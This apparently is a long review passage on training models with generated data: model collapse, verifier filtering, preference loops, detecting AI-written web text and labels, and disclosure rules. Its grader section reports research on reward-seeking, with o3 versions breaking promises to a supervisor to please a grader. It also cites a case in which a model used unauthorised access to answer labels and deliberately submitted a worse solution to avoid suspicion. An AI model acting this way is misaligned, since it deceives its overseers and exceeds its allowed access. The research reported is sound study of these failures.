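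### Repeated training of capable models

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (2026), Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues repeated the loop with the open OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens and then continued its pre-training on them. The table shows the results when the models wrote without a prompt. The benchmark score is the average of six tests.

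| Round | 7B: benchmark score | 7B: perplexity | 13B: benchmark score | 13B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| 1 | 59.5 | 11.34 | 64.5 | 9.32 |
| 2 | 58.9 | 11.65 | 64.2 | 9.96 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |

The decline is small but steady, and prompts from real documents did not prevent it. A billion tokens of curated real data raised the smaller model's score to 60.6 and left the larger one's at 65.3, so further training alone doesn't explain the loss. In a one-round test with the smaller model, selecting text by perplexity did not improve on the starting score. The smaller model lost 3 points on Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, but only 0.4 on the common-sense test HellaSwag. That would fit a loss of rarer facts, though the larger model's results show this contrast less clearly.

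Nakamura and colleagues conclude that models which seem to improve themselves probably do so because of pipelines that people designed, with prompts and checks that bring in outside information. Their own loop used only the perplexity filter and mixed in no human text. It therefore resembles real model development in the size of the models but not in the data.

Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues are building collapsebench, a common test framework that automates the cycle of selecting data, training and generating (*Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*). In continued pre-training with a high share of synthetic data, accuracy fell consistently over the iterations. Realistic selection of the generated data reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. *No Model Required* (2026) reports a similar result from fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over six generations. Filtering the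 text by how unpredictable it was slowed the loss of diversity but did not stop it.

Repeated rounds of generation don't always pass errors from one round to the next. In SynPro, Yu and Xiong's method, the generator rewrites the original human documents in every round, not its own earlier rewrites, so a detail lost in one round can reappear in the next. Counting rounds can therefore exaggerate the risk, which also depends on how many models separate a piece of training text from the human original.

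### Several models training on each other's outputs

The web contains text from many models, so a new model will rarely train only on its predecessor's output. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, simulated this with two or three models that shared some public data but also had private data. One model's private data was science questions, and another's was school mathematics problems. In each generation, every model trained on 12,500 examples that could include text from all the models. The table shows how losses (lower is better) changed over 15 generations for two 1-billion-parameter Llama models.

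| Generated share of training data | Science model on science | Maths model on maths | Science model on maths | Maths model on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 → 2.9 | 1.2 → 1.2 | 2.0 → 2.5 | 3.7 → 4.2 |
| Half | 2.8 → 2.9 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| All | 2.8 → 3.0 | 1.2 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 3.7 → 3.0 |

When half the data was generated, each model learned from the other's speciality and got almost no worse at its own. Experiments with a single model can't show this benefit, because a model's own output contains nothing new to it. But the models also became more alike: the similarity of their answers to the science prompts rose from 0.73 to 0.88, whereas without generated data it fell to 0.70. This suggests one way models from different companies could come to share mistakes.

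Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether many models resist degradation better than one. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled the outputs and divided them among the models again. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, but over ten rounds a group of four had the lowest average perplexity. The group of 16 started badly and improved. With a larger model of 350 million parameters, a group of 16 did best over ten rounds. Adding 10 per cent real data in each round narrowed the differences but hardly changed the pattern.

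Each model in a group of 16 also trained on only a sixteenth of the degraded text, which could protect it even if variety had no effect. Hodel and West tested this and other explanations and found that none fully accounted for the result. They used the same five-way beam search as Shumailov and colleagues, though the pattern also appeared with random sampling. The copies differed only in which part of one dataset they trained on, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether today's commercial models are different enough to protect each other.

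### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines many generations, large models, realistic filtering and a direct measure of rare cases. The table compares the studies that come closest on at least one of these features.

| Study | Generations | Largest model | Human data in later training | Selection of generated text | Tracks rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* | 1 | 3 billion | Yes, in mixtures | Simple rules | No |
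| Nakamura and colleagues | 3 | 13 billion | No | Perplexity, in one test | No |
| Vu and colleagues | Up to 15 | 3 billion | Yes, in mixtures | None | No |
| Guo and colleagues | 10 | 7 billion | No | Scores from another model | Yes |

The study by Guo and colleagues comes closest to real model development, but every new model was fine-tuned from the same pre-trained one. That model had already learned the rare forms from human text, so it could supply some of what the generated passages had lost. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) finds signs of such retained knowledge in a pre-trained model. Fine-tuning experiments may therefore understate the degradation in models trained from scratch.

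The same paper shows that average loss can level off even when a model has lost much of its coverage of rare words. The researchers trained a tiny model from scratch in each of six generations, starting with 60,000 characters of Darwin's writing. With only generated text, error on human text rose in every generation, and the model's coverage of rare words fell to 4 per cent of its starting value. With 30 per cent fresh human text, both measures settled within two generations. The fresh text prevented collapse under the definition based on endlessly rising loss, but coverage of rare words settled at only 41 per cent of its starting value.

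Counting rare items may not be enough either. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), a study of image generators, warns that the number of examples in a rare category can stay stable or even grow while its most characteristic examples disappear. A language model, for instance, could keep mentioning corncrakes at the right rate while describing them more and more like robins.

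A useful experiment would train each generation from scratch on a sample from a growing pool of human and generated text, with filters like those developers use. Before starting, the researchers would choose facts, words and dialects of known frequency, and would test the models on each group separately. They would also need a parallel series without generated text, to separate the effect of the generator from that of the filter. Training ten generations of a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens each would take about 80,000 processor hours on NVIDIA A100s. This figure uses the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token and excludes the time needed to generate the text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data* used over 100,000 processor hours, so a large developer could run several versions of the experiment.

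## Whether checking generated data removes its errors

Most experiments in which models degrade use generated data that nobody checked for accuracy. But developers often check generated data, for instance by running generated programs and discarding those that crash. Such a check can add information that the generator lacks, and how much it adds depends on what is used to judge the data.

### Why selection can add information

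A generator often produces a correct answer but gives a wrong one a higher probability. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small neural network on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 1 per cent of the true one. When the network wrote the most likely token at each step, it was correct 20.2 per cent of the time. When it kept 50 candidate answers, at least one was correct for 60.4 per cent of the matrices, but the candidate it gave the highest probability was correct for only 19.2 per cent. A check that picked out a correct candidate whenever there was one would therefore triple the accuracy without any new answers.

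Let a be the share of generated answers that are right, φ the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and ψ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. After filtering, the share of right answers is

aφ / (aφ + (1 − a)ψ)

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers and gets 60 per cent of them right. The table compares a perfect verifier with two that each accept 90 per cent of the right answers.

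| Verifier | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept answers that are right | Information per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 600 | 0 | 100% | 0.97 bits |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers | 540 | 80 | 87% | 0.39 bits |
| Shares the generator's mistakes and accepts 80% of wrong answers | 540 | 320 | 63% | 0.01 bits |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The verifier that shares the generator's mistakes provides almost no information, and its filtered data is barely better than the unfiltered data. A developer who tests the two imperfect verifiers only on correct answers will see no difference between them. The test has to include wrong answers, and these should come from the same generator, because a verifier may easily reject other models' mistakes but miss this generator's.

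### How independent different checks are

The table ranks common checks by how little their verdicts depend on the generator, starting with the most independent.

| Check | What determines the verdict | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or executed code | Fixed rules, or what the program does when it runs | A proof of the wrong statement, or a bug that no test triggers |
| Known answer | An answer obtained without the generator | Faulty working that ends in the right answer |
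| Source document | A text the generator didn't write | Mistakes in the source |
| Different model | That model's judgement | Mistakes that both models make |
| Same model | The generator's own judgement | Any mistake the generator consistently makes |

A check can also be less reliable in practice than it appears. If the generator writes the tests for its own program, it may misread the task in the same way both times, and the incorrect program will then pass. Similarly, developers often use a model to compare a generated text with its source, so even though the source is independent, the comparison is only as accurate as that model.

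A verifier can be independent of the generator and still be inaccurate. One that accepts answers by tossing a coin is completely independent but useless, because it accepts correct and incorrect answers at the same rate (φ = ψ). A different model can also be a poor verifier if it prefers its own style or makes many of the same errors as the generator.

### How many mistakes a verifier can make

Feng and colleagues prove that an imperfect verifier can be enough. In their mathematical model, each item has one of two labels and a generator gets some of the labels wrong. With unlimited data, a model trained on the filtered labels becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below

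p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The threshold p* is the error rate at which exactly half of the accepted labels are right. If the error rate is above p*, the trained model gets every label wrong.

For the two imperfect verifiers in the example, p* is 0.82 and 0.53. The generator's error rate of 0.40 is below both, and also below the threshold of 0.50 for unfiltered data. Taken literally, the theorem implies that this developer doesn't need a verifier. This is because it treats wrong labels as random noise, which averages out in a large dataset. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, object that this ignores how a real generator's errors depend on the question. If a generator gives the same wrong date for a treaty every time, generating more data won't correct the error.

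In the eigenvalue task, a new network trained on 10 million unfiltered generated answers, 50 times the size of the original dataset, did worse than the generator. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. Feng and colleagues also tried verifiers that accepted every right answer and some of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new network overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65, where the verifier could accept roughly 54 per cent of wrong answers. Since the generator was right only a fifth of the time, about two thirds of the accepted answers would still have been wrong.

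A second experiment used news summarisation, which has no single right answer. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They selected from the generated summaries in three ways: by overlap in wording with the professional summaries, by low perplexity under a stronger Llama 3 model, and by low perplexity under the generator itself.

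Selecting summaries by their overlap in wording worked best. The top eighth of the generated summaries made better training data than the full set of professional ones, although the test used the same measure of overlap as the selection. The other results seem to contradict the ranking of checks. Selection by Llama 3 was about as good as random selection, whereas training on the generator's own selection produced a model that outperformed the generator.

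Feng and colleagues explain that the generator selected summaries that were easy to learn from, and that it chose from far more articles than it had trained on. The additional articles provided new information from people, even though the summaries did not. Llama 3 wrote better summaries, but its perplexity scores poorly identified which of Llama 2's summaries were good. Developers therefore need to measure how well a verifier separates good outputs from bad ones for the particular generator they are using. Feng and colleagues suggest estimating p* before training, which requires some reference answers.

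### Where repeated checking leads

A filter that improves one round of training may not keep improving later ones. Yi and colleagues study a loop in which a model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the next model trains on what remains. The model estimates the parameters θ of a linear rule, and the verifier accepts items that roughly fit its own idea of the rule, θ_c. In a simplified version without random noise, each round reduces the distance between the two by a constant factor ρ below 1:

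θₖ₊₁ = θ_c + ρ(θₖ − θ_c)

Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's idea of it is 11, the first model's estimate is 7, and ρ is 0.8.

| Rounds | Estimate | Error | Distance from the verifier's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 8.95 | 1.05 | 2.05 |
| 6 | 9.95 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 10.57 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 10.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

If the verifier is biased, the estimate passes close to the truth and then moves on towards the verifier's value. If the developer also uses the verifier to test the models, the score improves in every round, even when the error grows. Yi and colleagues prove that a stricter verifier speeds up this movement but doesn't change where it ends, provided that the amount of accepted data keeps growing. If the verifier has no bias, the estimate approaches the truth, but only over repeated rounds.

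The early improvement occurs because the filter reduces random error by rejecting items that poorly match the verifier's criteria. This may also introduce a consistent error. Filtering helps as long as the reduction in random error is larger than any consistent error it adds, so it helps most when the original model learned from little data.

Yi and colleagues tested verification on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images, and in each of 40 rounds a verifier kept the 10% of generated images it rated most realistic. The generator's score on a standard measure of image error fell to 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. But the verifier had also trained on those 60,000 images, so it was passing on what it had learned from real data. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

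In a third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, to summarise news over 15 rounds. Selecting summaries by their overlap with human ones raised the test score for several rounds before it levelled off. Without selection, the score fluctuated around its starting value but did not collapse.

The amount of data also matters. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports experiments on mathematical reasoning in which a reward model filtered the generated solutions. With a constant amount of data per round, performance first rose and then fell. Increasing the amount from round to round gave steadier gains, though some of those runs also declined after very long training.

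Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, try to train a filter that always pulls a model back towards the truth. If e is the difference between the estimated and the true parameters, the filter has to satisfy a contraction condition, which in its simplest form is

‖e after filtering‖² ≤ (1 − c) · ‖e before filtering‖²

where c is between 0 and 1 and may grow with the error. A small neural network learns to weight each generated item so that the condition holds. Han and colleagues present this as a way to avoid collapse with datasets of constant size. However, their proof assumes that random error shrinks to zero, which they justify by letting the datasets grow, even if only slowly.

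The filter was tested only on simulated bell curves with up to 25 dimensions. It was trained on points labelled good if they were among the 70 per cent closest to the true mean, and bad otherwise. The filter kept the estimates near the truth, but its training labels were based on the true mean. A developer without such labels would have to get them from people or another model, and the filter would then pull the estimates towards whatever those labels favoured.

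### Loops that follow a preference

Many selections don't aim at accuracy. Image generators often show users four versions of a picture, and users choose one to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study what happens when only the chosen images train the next model. If r(x) is the reward that describes how much users like image x, and they choose from a very large number of candidates, the probability of that image changes to

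pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r) over the current images)

Under this formula, a small preference compounds with every round. Suppose half of the images are drawings and half are photographs, and the reward for a drawing is higher by 0.5. A user shown one of each would choose the drawing 62 per cent of the time. After one round, 62 per cent of the generated images are drawings. After ten rounds, 99.3 per cent are, although users would still choose the photograph 38 per cent of the time. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop ends with only the highest-reward images. They also show that t rounds of selection are equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of 1/t for moving away from the original model, so the penalty weakens with each round without anyone deciding that it should.

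The researchers then repeatedly retrained an image generator on 2,500 images selected from 50,000. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the image showed an aeroplane, the generator eventually produced almost nothing but aeroplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any of ten categories, the shares of the categories still became more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A developer could easily overlook this effect, since the second reward isn't tied to a particular category.

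Mixing real images into every round kept the shares roughly equal while the average reward still rose. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can drift if the mixture contains enough real data. When users choose one of K images, the proof applies only if the selected images make up less than 1/K of the training data, which is a quarter for the usual choice of four. Real data also has to outweigh any deliberate manipulation. In similar image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount is not enough when attackers choose some of the images.

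### Code models that review their own code

Programs are unusually easy to check because a computer can run them. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four small code models over five rounds on programs the models had generated. In each round, a model generated programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on these for 3,000 steps.

Some filters applied external rules, such as requiring programs to compile, or to be long enough and not too repetitive. Others used the model to review its own programs, keeping either the quarter that were most predictable to it or the quarter for which it gave the verdict "good" the highest probability relative to "bad". The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval.

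| Model | At the start | No review | Program must compile | Model's own "good" or "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 15.9 |

Every model got much worse with every filter. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training requires external checks and warn that a model reviewing its own work can come to approve programs indiscriminately. They prove that once a model is equally likely to accept any program it writes (φ = ψ in the notation above), its review has the same effect as no review. After five rounds, 32.0 per cent of the programs that the Qwen model approved passed an execution check, compared with 33.4 per cent without review and 89.8 per cent with the compilation filter.

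Yet the model's own review gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. The differences are small. HumanEval+ has only 164 tasks, so 2.5 percentage points is about four tasks. On MBPP+, another programming test, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no review. The study therefore doesn't show that external checks work better than self-review.

The study by Song and colleagues also doesn't test a strong external check. None of its filters compared a program's output with the right answer, as the tests in DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's pipelines do, so a program that compiled could pass and still return the wrong result. Even the execution check was lenient. In SantaCoder's first round with the compilation filter, 88.2 per cent of sampled programs passed, including 76.2 per cent that had stopped because a software library was missing. Only 12.0 per cent ran without an error.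 When Song and colleagues added 5 per cent of fresh, verified code to one loop, the final score was 18 per cent of the starting score, compared with 25 per cent without the addition, so a small amount of good data did not prevent the decline in a loop with a weak check.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

Testing a program's output is a stronger check, but the tests cover only the cases their writer thought of. A sorting function may pass every test and still fail on an empty list. HumanEval+ uses the same tasks as HumanEval, with many more test cases for each. Before any repeated training, Song and colleagues' Qwen model solved 45.1 per cent of the tasks according to the HumanEval tests and 37.2 per cent according to the HumanEval+ tests, so more than a sixth of its apparent successes were wrong. For the other three models, the share was between 10 and 14 per cent.

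Such gaps matter most for difficult tasks. Suppose a set of tests accepts every right program and 2 per cent of wrong ones. If the generator is right 60 per cent of the time, about 99 per cent of the accepted programs are right. If it is right only 1 per cent of the time, about 34 per cent are. A developer who samples thousands of attempts at a hard task to find a rare success may therefore collect mostly wrong programs that the tests fail to catch. Training on these programs teaches the model to exploit the gaps in the tests.

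For essays, advice or summaries, developers may have no correct answer to test the verifier against. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes one true rule and that language may not have one. Without such a rule, a developer can still see that a loop is moving towards the verifier's preferences, but can't measure how far those preferences are from the truth.

### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

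Even error-free grading doesn't show why a model gave the right answer. When the grader rewards what the user wants, a model that tries to satisfy the user behaves identically to one that tries to satisfy the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

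They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They used documents because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. Both copies were then given a programming task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often the copies broke it.

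| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions also followed the grader's supposed coding style preferences more often, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations. In a separate test, the researchers compared GPT-OSS-120B with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. On average, the original shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference, and the cheating version shifted 86.

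The invented documents may have had side effects. In the early version, both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its usual level, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies partly corrects for this. The model tested also had no safety training, so the results don't show how often the released o3 behaves this way.

A filter on outputs can't detect a model's tendency to try to satisfy its grader as long as the model does so by doing good work. The tendency becomes a problem when the grader is wrong, absent or open to manipulation. Known answers, for example, are an independent check only while the model can't read them. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would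 look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Proof checking in mathematics

Machine-checked mathematics comes closest to having a perfect verifier. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Confident wording has no effect on the result, so a model can pass only by supplying a valid proof. Because the checker accepts effectively no invalid proofs, a generator that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts can still produce a dataset of correct ones.

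Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 example in which Trinh and colleagues verified solutions to mathematical Olympiad geometry problems with a symbolic deduction engine, a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules. Such checks also catch small slips. In a formal proof, for instance, a sign error makes the step that depends on it fail.

A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If a model leaves out a condition when translating a conjecture into Lean, it may prove something easier than the original. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, but this is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

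Perfect checking also changes which problems appear in the training data. Suppose half of a set of problems are easy and half are hard, and a generator proves 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones with one attempt at each. All the accepted proofs are right, but 90 per cent of them are for easy problems. If the developer repeats this with each new model, hard problems can stay rare in the data. The developer can restore the balance by making more attempts at the hard problems and keeping the same number of proofs for every problem, except for those the generator never solves.

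## Whether developers can tell model-made data from human data

When no program can check an answer, developers rely on human data. They keep human text in the training data to prevent degradation, and they use a sample of human labels to correct a judge model's labels. Neither method works if a model produced the supposedly human text or labels.

An audit can understate a judge's bias if the human labellers copy some of their verdicts from the judge. In the earlier example, a judge approved 67 per cent of a sample and people approved 60 per cent, so the developer subtracted 7 points from the judge's overall figure. If the labellers had copied 30 per cent of their verdicts from the judge, their approval rate would have been about 62 per cent, and the developer would have subtracted only 5 points. If they had copied every verdict, the developer would have found no bias.

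### How much web text models have written

The largest recent measurement is the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sampled 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, taking 10,000 pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. A detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully generated). The researchers counted every page that scored 0.2 or more, so the count includes pages that a person wrote and a model substantially edited.

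In the July 2026 sample, 10 per cent of pages reached the threshold. Many of the others date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among pages dated after the release, 35 per cent reached it. However, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date in their code, and these are not a random sample, so the 35 per cent figure may not hold for undated pages.

The rate also depends on the type of site:

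| Domain | Flagged in early 2021 | Flagged in 2026 | Pages sampled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.09% | 9.35% | 41,116 |
| .org | 0.83% | 4.59% | 6,363 |
| .edu | 0.57% | 1.03% | 1,571 |
| .gov | 0.41% | 0.76% | 669 |

The detector flagged about 1 per cent of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which is a reasonable estimate of how often it wrongly flags human writing. A commercial detector from the same company, Pangram, flagged very few of the early pages, which supports this estimate. The detector flagged only about five .gov pages from 2026, too few to show an increase. If the error rates have not changed, people wrote roughly one in nine of the flagged .com pages and about half of the flagged .edu and .gov pages.

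Detectors are better at estimating the share of pages that are model-made than at identifying which ones are. Pew Research Center compared Open Pangram with the commercial version on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96 per cent of them. But because most pages are human-written, two detectors would agree on about 90 per cent by chance, and the chance-corrected agreement (κ) was only 0.61. If both flag about the same number of pages, roughly a third of those flagged by one are not flagged by the other. A developer who deletes flagged pages would therefore be left with a noticeably different collection depending on the detector.

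In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled new websites, which the Internet Archive first captured between August 2022 and May 2025, and ran a detector on the longest paragraph of each. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35 per cent of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The share of wholly generated sites is lower. The distinction matters for training because assisted text, like a faithful rephrasing, can still carry a person's own observations.

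Both studies that reported 35 per cent used Pangram detectors, so the two figures do not independently confirm each other. One figure also covers sites that were new in a given month, while the other covers all dated pages since late 2022 that were still online in 2026. The detector that Dolezal and colleagues used failed to recognise text from two older OpenAI models, so their estimate of zero generated text before ChatGPT may be slightly too low. Still, the evidence for an upward trend does not come from detectors alone. Bestvater and colleagues found that on pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as frequent between 2023 and 2026, and the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly three times as frequent. Some of this increase could come from people picking up the habits of chatbots.

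The average similarity in meaning among generated and assisted sites was also 33 per cent higher than among human sites, which fits the concern about lost variety. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the monthly share of AI text and the rate of false claims, but with 50 fact-checkers and 33 monthly samples they could have missed a modest one.

None of these figures measures the share of generated text in a finished training set, because developers filter the pages first. Suppose 10 per cent of pages are generated, and a quality filter keeps 8 per cent of human pages but 20 per cent of generated ones because they are fluent and tidy. Generated pages would then make up 22 per cent of the filtered set. A filter that favours university sites could instead reduce their share.

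### Model use by paid workers

Veselovsky and colleagues estimated from just 46 summaries written in June 2023 that a third or more of crowd workers used a language model. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

A much larger study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), found far less use of AI. The researchers recruited 408 weekly ChatGPT users who took paid studies on Prolific, a platform for research participants, and matched their donated chat histories with 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had answered or materially contributed to a response in 1.0 per cent of submissions, with no detectable increase over time. About 68 per cent of the workers had used it this way at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions.

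This average is reassuring for a developer who draws on many workers, but less so for one whose labels come mostly from a few prolific workers. The true rate on Prolific could also be higher or lower than the study found. The study covers only ChatGPT, and three quarters of the donors used another AI service more than once a month, so it may have missed some AI use. But weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on it more than other workers do, which could make the estimate too high.

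Existing safeguards would not catch much of this use. Prolific's detector screens only open-ended answers, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the form most training labels take. Workers received payment for 99.6 per cent of assisted submissions, including all 60 with a payment decision where the instructions explicitly banned AI.

Rates of suspected model use differ widely between survey platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged participants who admitted using a model, who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text at least once, or who pasted at least once per open-ended question. They flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 84 per cent on Mechanical Turk.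 They could not confirm individual cases, and 41 per cent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few coordinated groups may have produced many of the answers.

Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the use of language models, but at least 27 per cent of participants may still have used one. Another 29 per cent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, so making chatbots harder to use did not ensure careful work.

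Researchers who notice model-written answers don't always remove them. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, including 38 who did so to train models. Of the 44 who had seen model-written answers, 57 per cent excluded at least some, but 14 per cent kept some without marking them. Many treated unusually fast work as a warning sign, but this may be unreliable. The participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using models took a median of ten minutes, against six for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant.

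Developers sometimes let annotators consult models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators verifying preference data for a reward model could use GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude and others. This can help them check facts, but the resulting label is no longer an independent human judgement. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured the effect on subjective tasks in an experiment with 410 annotators. Those who saw a model's suggestions were no faster, but they were more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to test models, some scores were much higher than with labels from unassisted people.

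### What each kind of evidence can establish

Detectors are less reliable on short texts. In tests by Dolezal and colleagues, one widely used detector, Binoculars, wrongly flagged 35 per cent of human texts of up to ten words, while the commercial Pangram detector made no errors above 50 words. Those tests used only 20 human texts per length range, so a detector that made no errors in a range could still have a true error rate of up to 14 per cent. Velutharambath and colleagues add that detectors get much worse when someone paraphrases the text or when the subject is unfamiliar. A label such as "answer A is better" has no style to examine. A record of keystrokes can help by showing how someone entered the label, but it does not show how they reached their answer.

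*Watermarks* are added while a model generates text. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and the generator slightly favours one half. Anyone with the key can then count how many tokens come from the favoured half. In 200 tokens of ordinary writing, the expected count is 100, and the chance of 130 or more is less than 1 in 50,000. In ten tokens, the chance of seven or more is 17 per cent. A strong watermark is therefore good evidence that a model wrote a long text, but a missing watermark is only weak evidence that a person did, because the model may not add watermarks or someone may have rewritten its output.

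Archives of older text offer the strongest evidence of human authorship for ordinary web pages. If a crawler saved a page in 2019, no chatbot of the current kind wrote it. The crawl date is better evidence than the date printed on the page, which the site's owner can change. A developer could also match new pages against old crawls to recognise human text that is still online. But a developer who trusts only old pages gives up all later human text, including anything written about more recent events.

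Provenance records let developers identify model-made data without guessing, if someone keeps the records from the start. The log that CuratorKIT attaches to each example lets a developer separate generated from original text years later, but it cannot reconstruct the origin of a page that arrived without a record. For the web, Dolezal and colleagues suggest cryptographic proof of human origin, similar to C2PA, a standard for signed records of how a file was made. A signature can show who vouched for a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that a human wrote the text, because a person can sign text generated by a model.

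### Screening a whole collection

When nothing is known about individual documents, a developer can at least ask whether a collection as a whole looks unusual. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a score based on three measurements: the variety of words, the share of rare phrases, and how much three small language models differ in how well they predict the text. Earlier research suggests that models differ less on generated text. The score is

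s = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) )

where f is the list of measurements for the collection, μ is their average in text known to predate widespread AI use, and Σ describes how they vary together in that older text. With a single measurement, this would be the number of standard deviations from normal. The developer needs no access to the generator, but does need a suitable sample of old text for each subject, because contracts are naturally more repetitive than news.

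The tests so far are tiny. In one, the researchers mixed eight ordinary sentences with six repetitive templates in varying proportions. The full score tracked the proportion well (a rank correlation of 0.93), but word variety alone did better (0.97). This test was easy because the repetitive templates contain few different words, while fluent model text may contain many. In a second test, the researchers removed the highest-scoring parts of a contaminated collection and trained a small model on the rest. The contamination had done no measurable harm, so removing it could not help. After they removed three quarters of the collection, the model recalled fewer facts because they had removed genuine documents too.

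Computing time is another obstacle. The unoptimised method takes about 3,700 to 7,000 hours per billion tokens on one processor core, and the largest developers train on more than 10 trillion tokens. Myakala and colleagues have not tested the method on writing by non-native speakers, whose narrower vocabulary could resemble the signal the score detects.

### Disclosure laws

Outsiders have even less information than developers about which data came from models, though two laws now require some disclosure. Under the European Commission's template, a provider must state whether it created synthetic data for training, or had others create it, and in which form, such as text or images. It must name any generators that are on the market and link to their own training data summaries where these exist. It must also give information about other generators, including its own unreleased models, and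 describe their training data in general terms if this is known and people need it to exercise their legal rights. The template has separate sections for public datasets and for labels that the provider commissioned from people. It does not require the provider to report how much model-written text a web crawl contains, or whether the paid labellers used chatbots.

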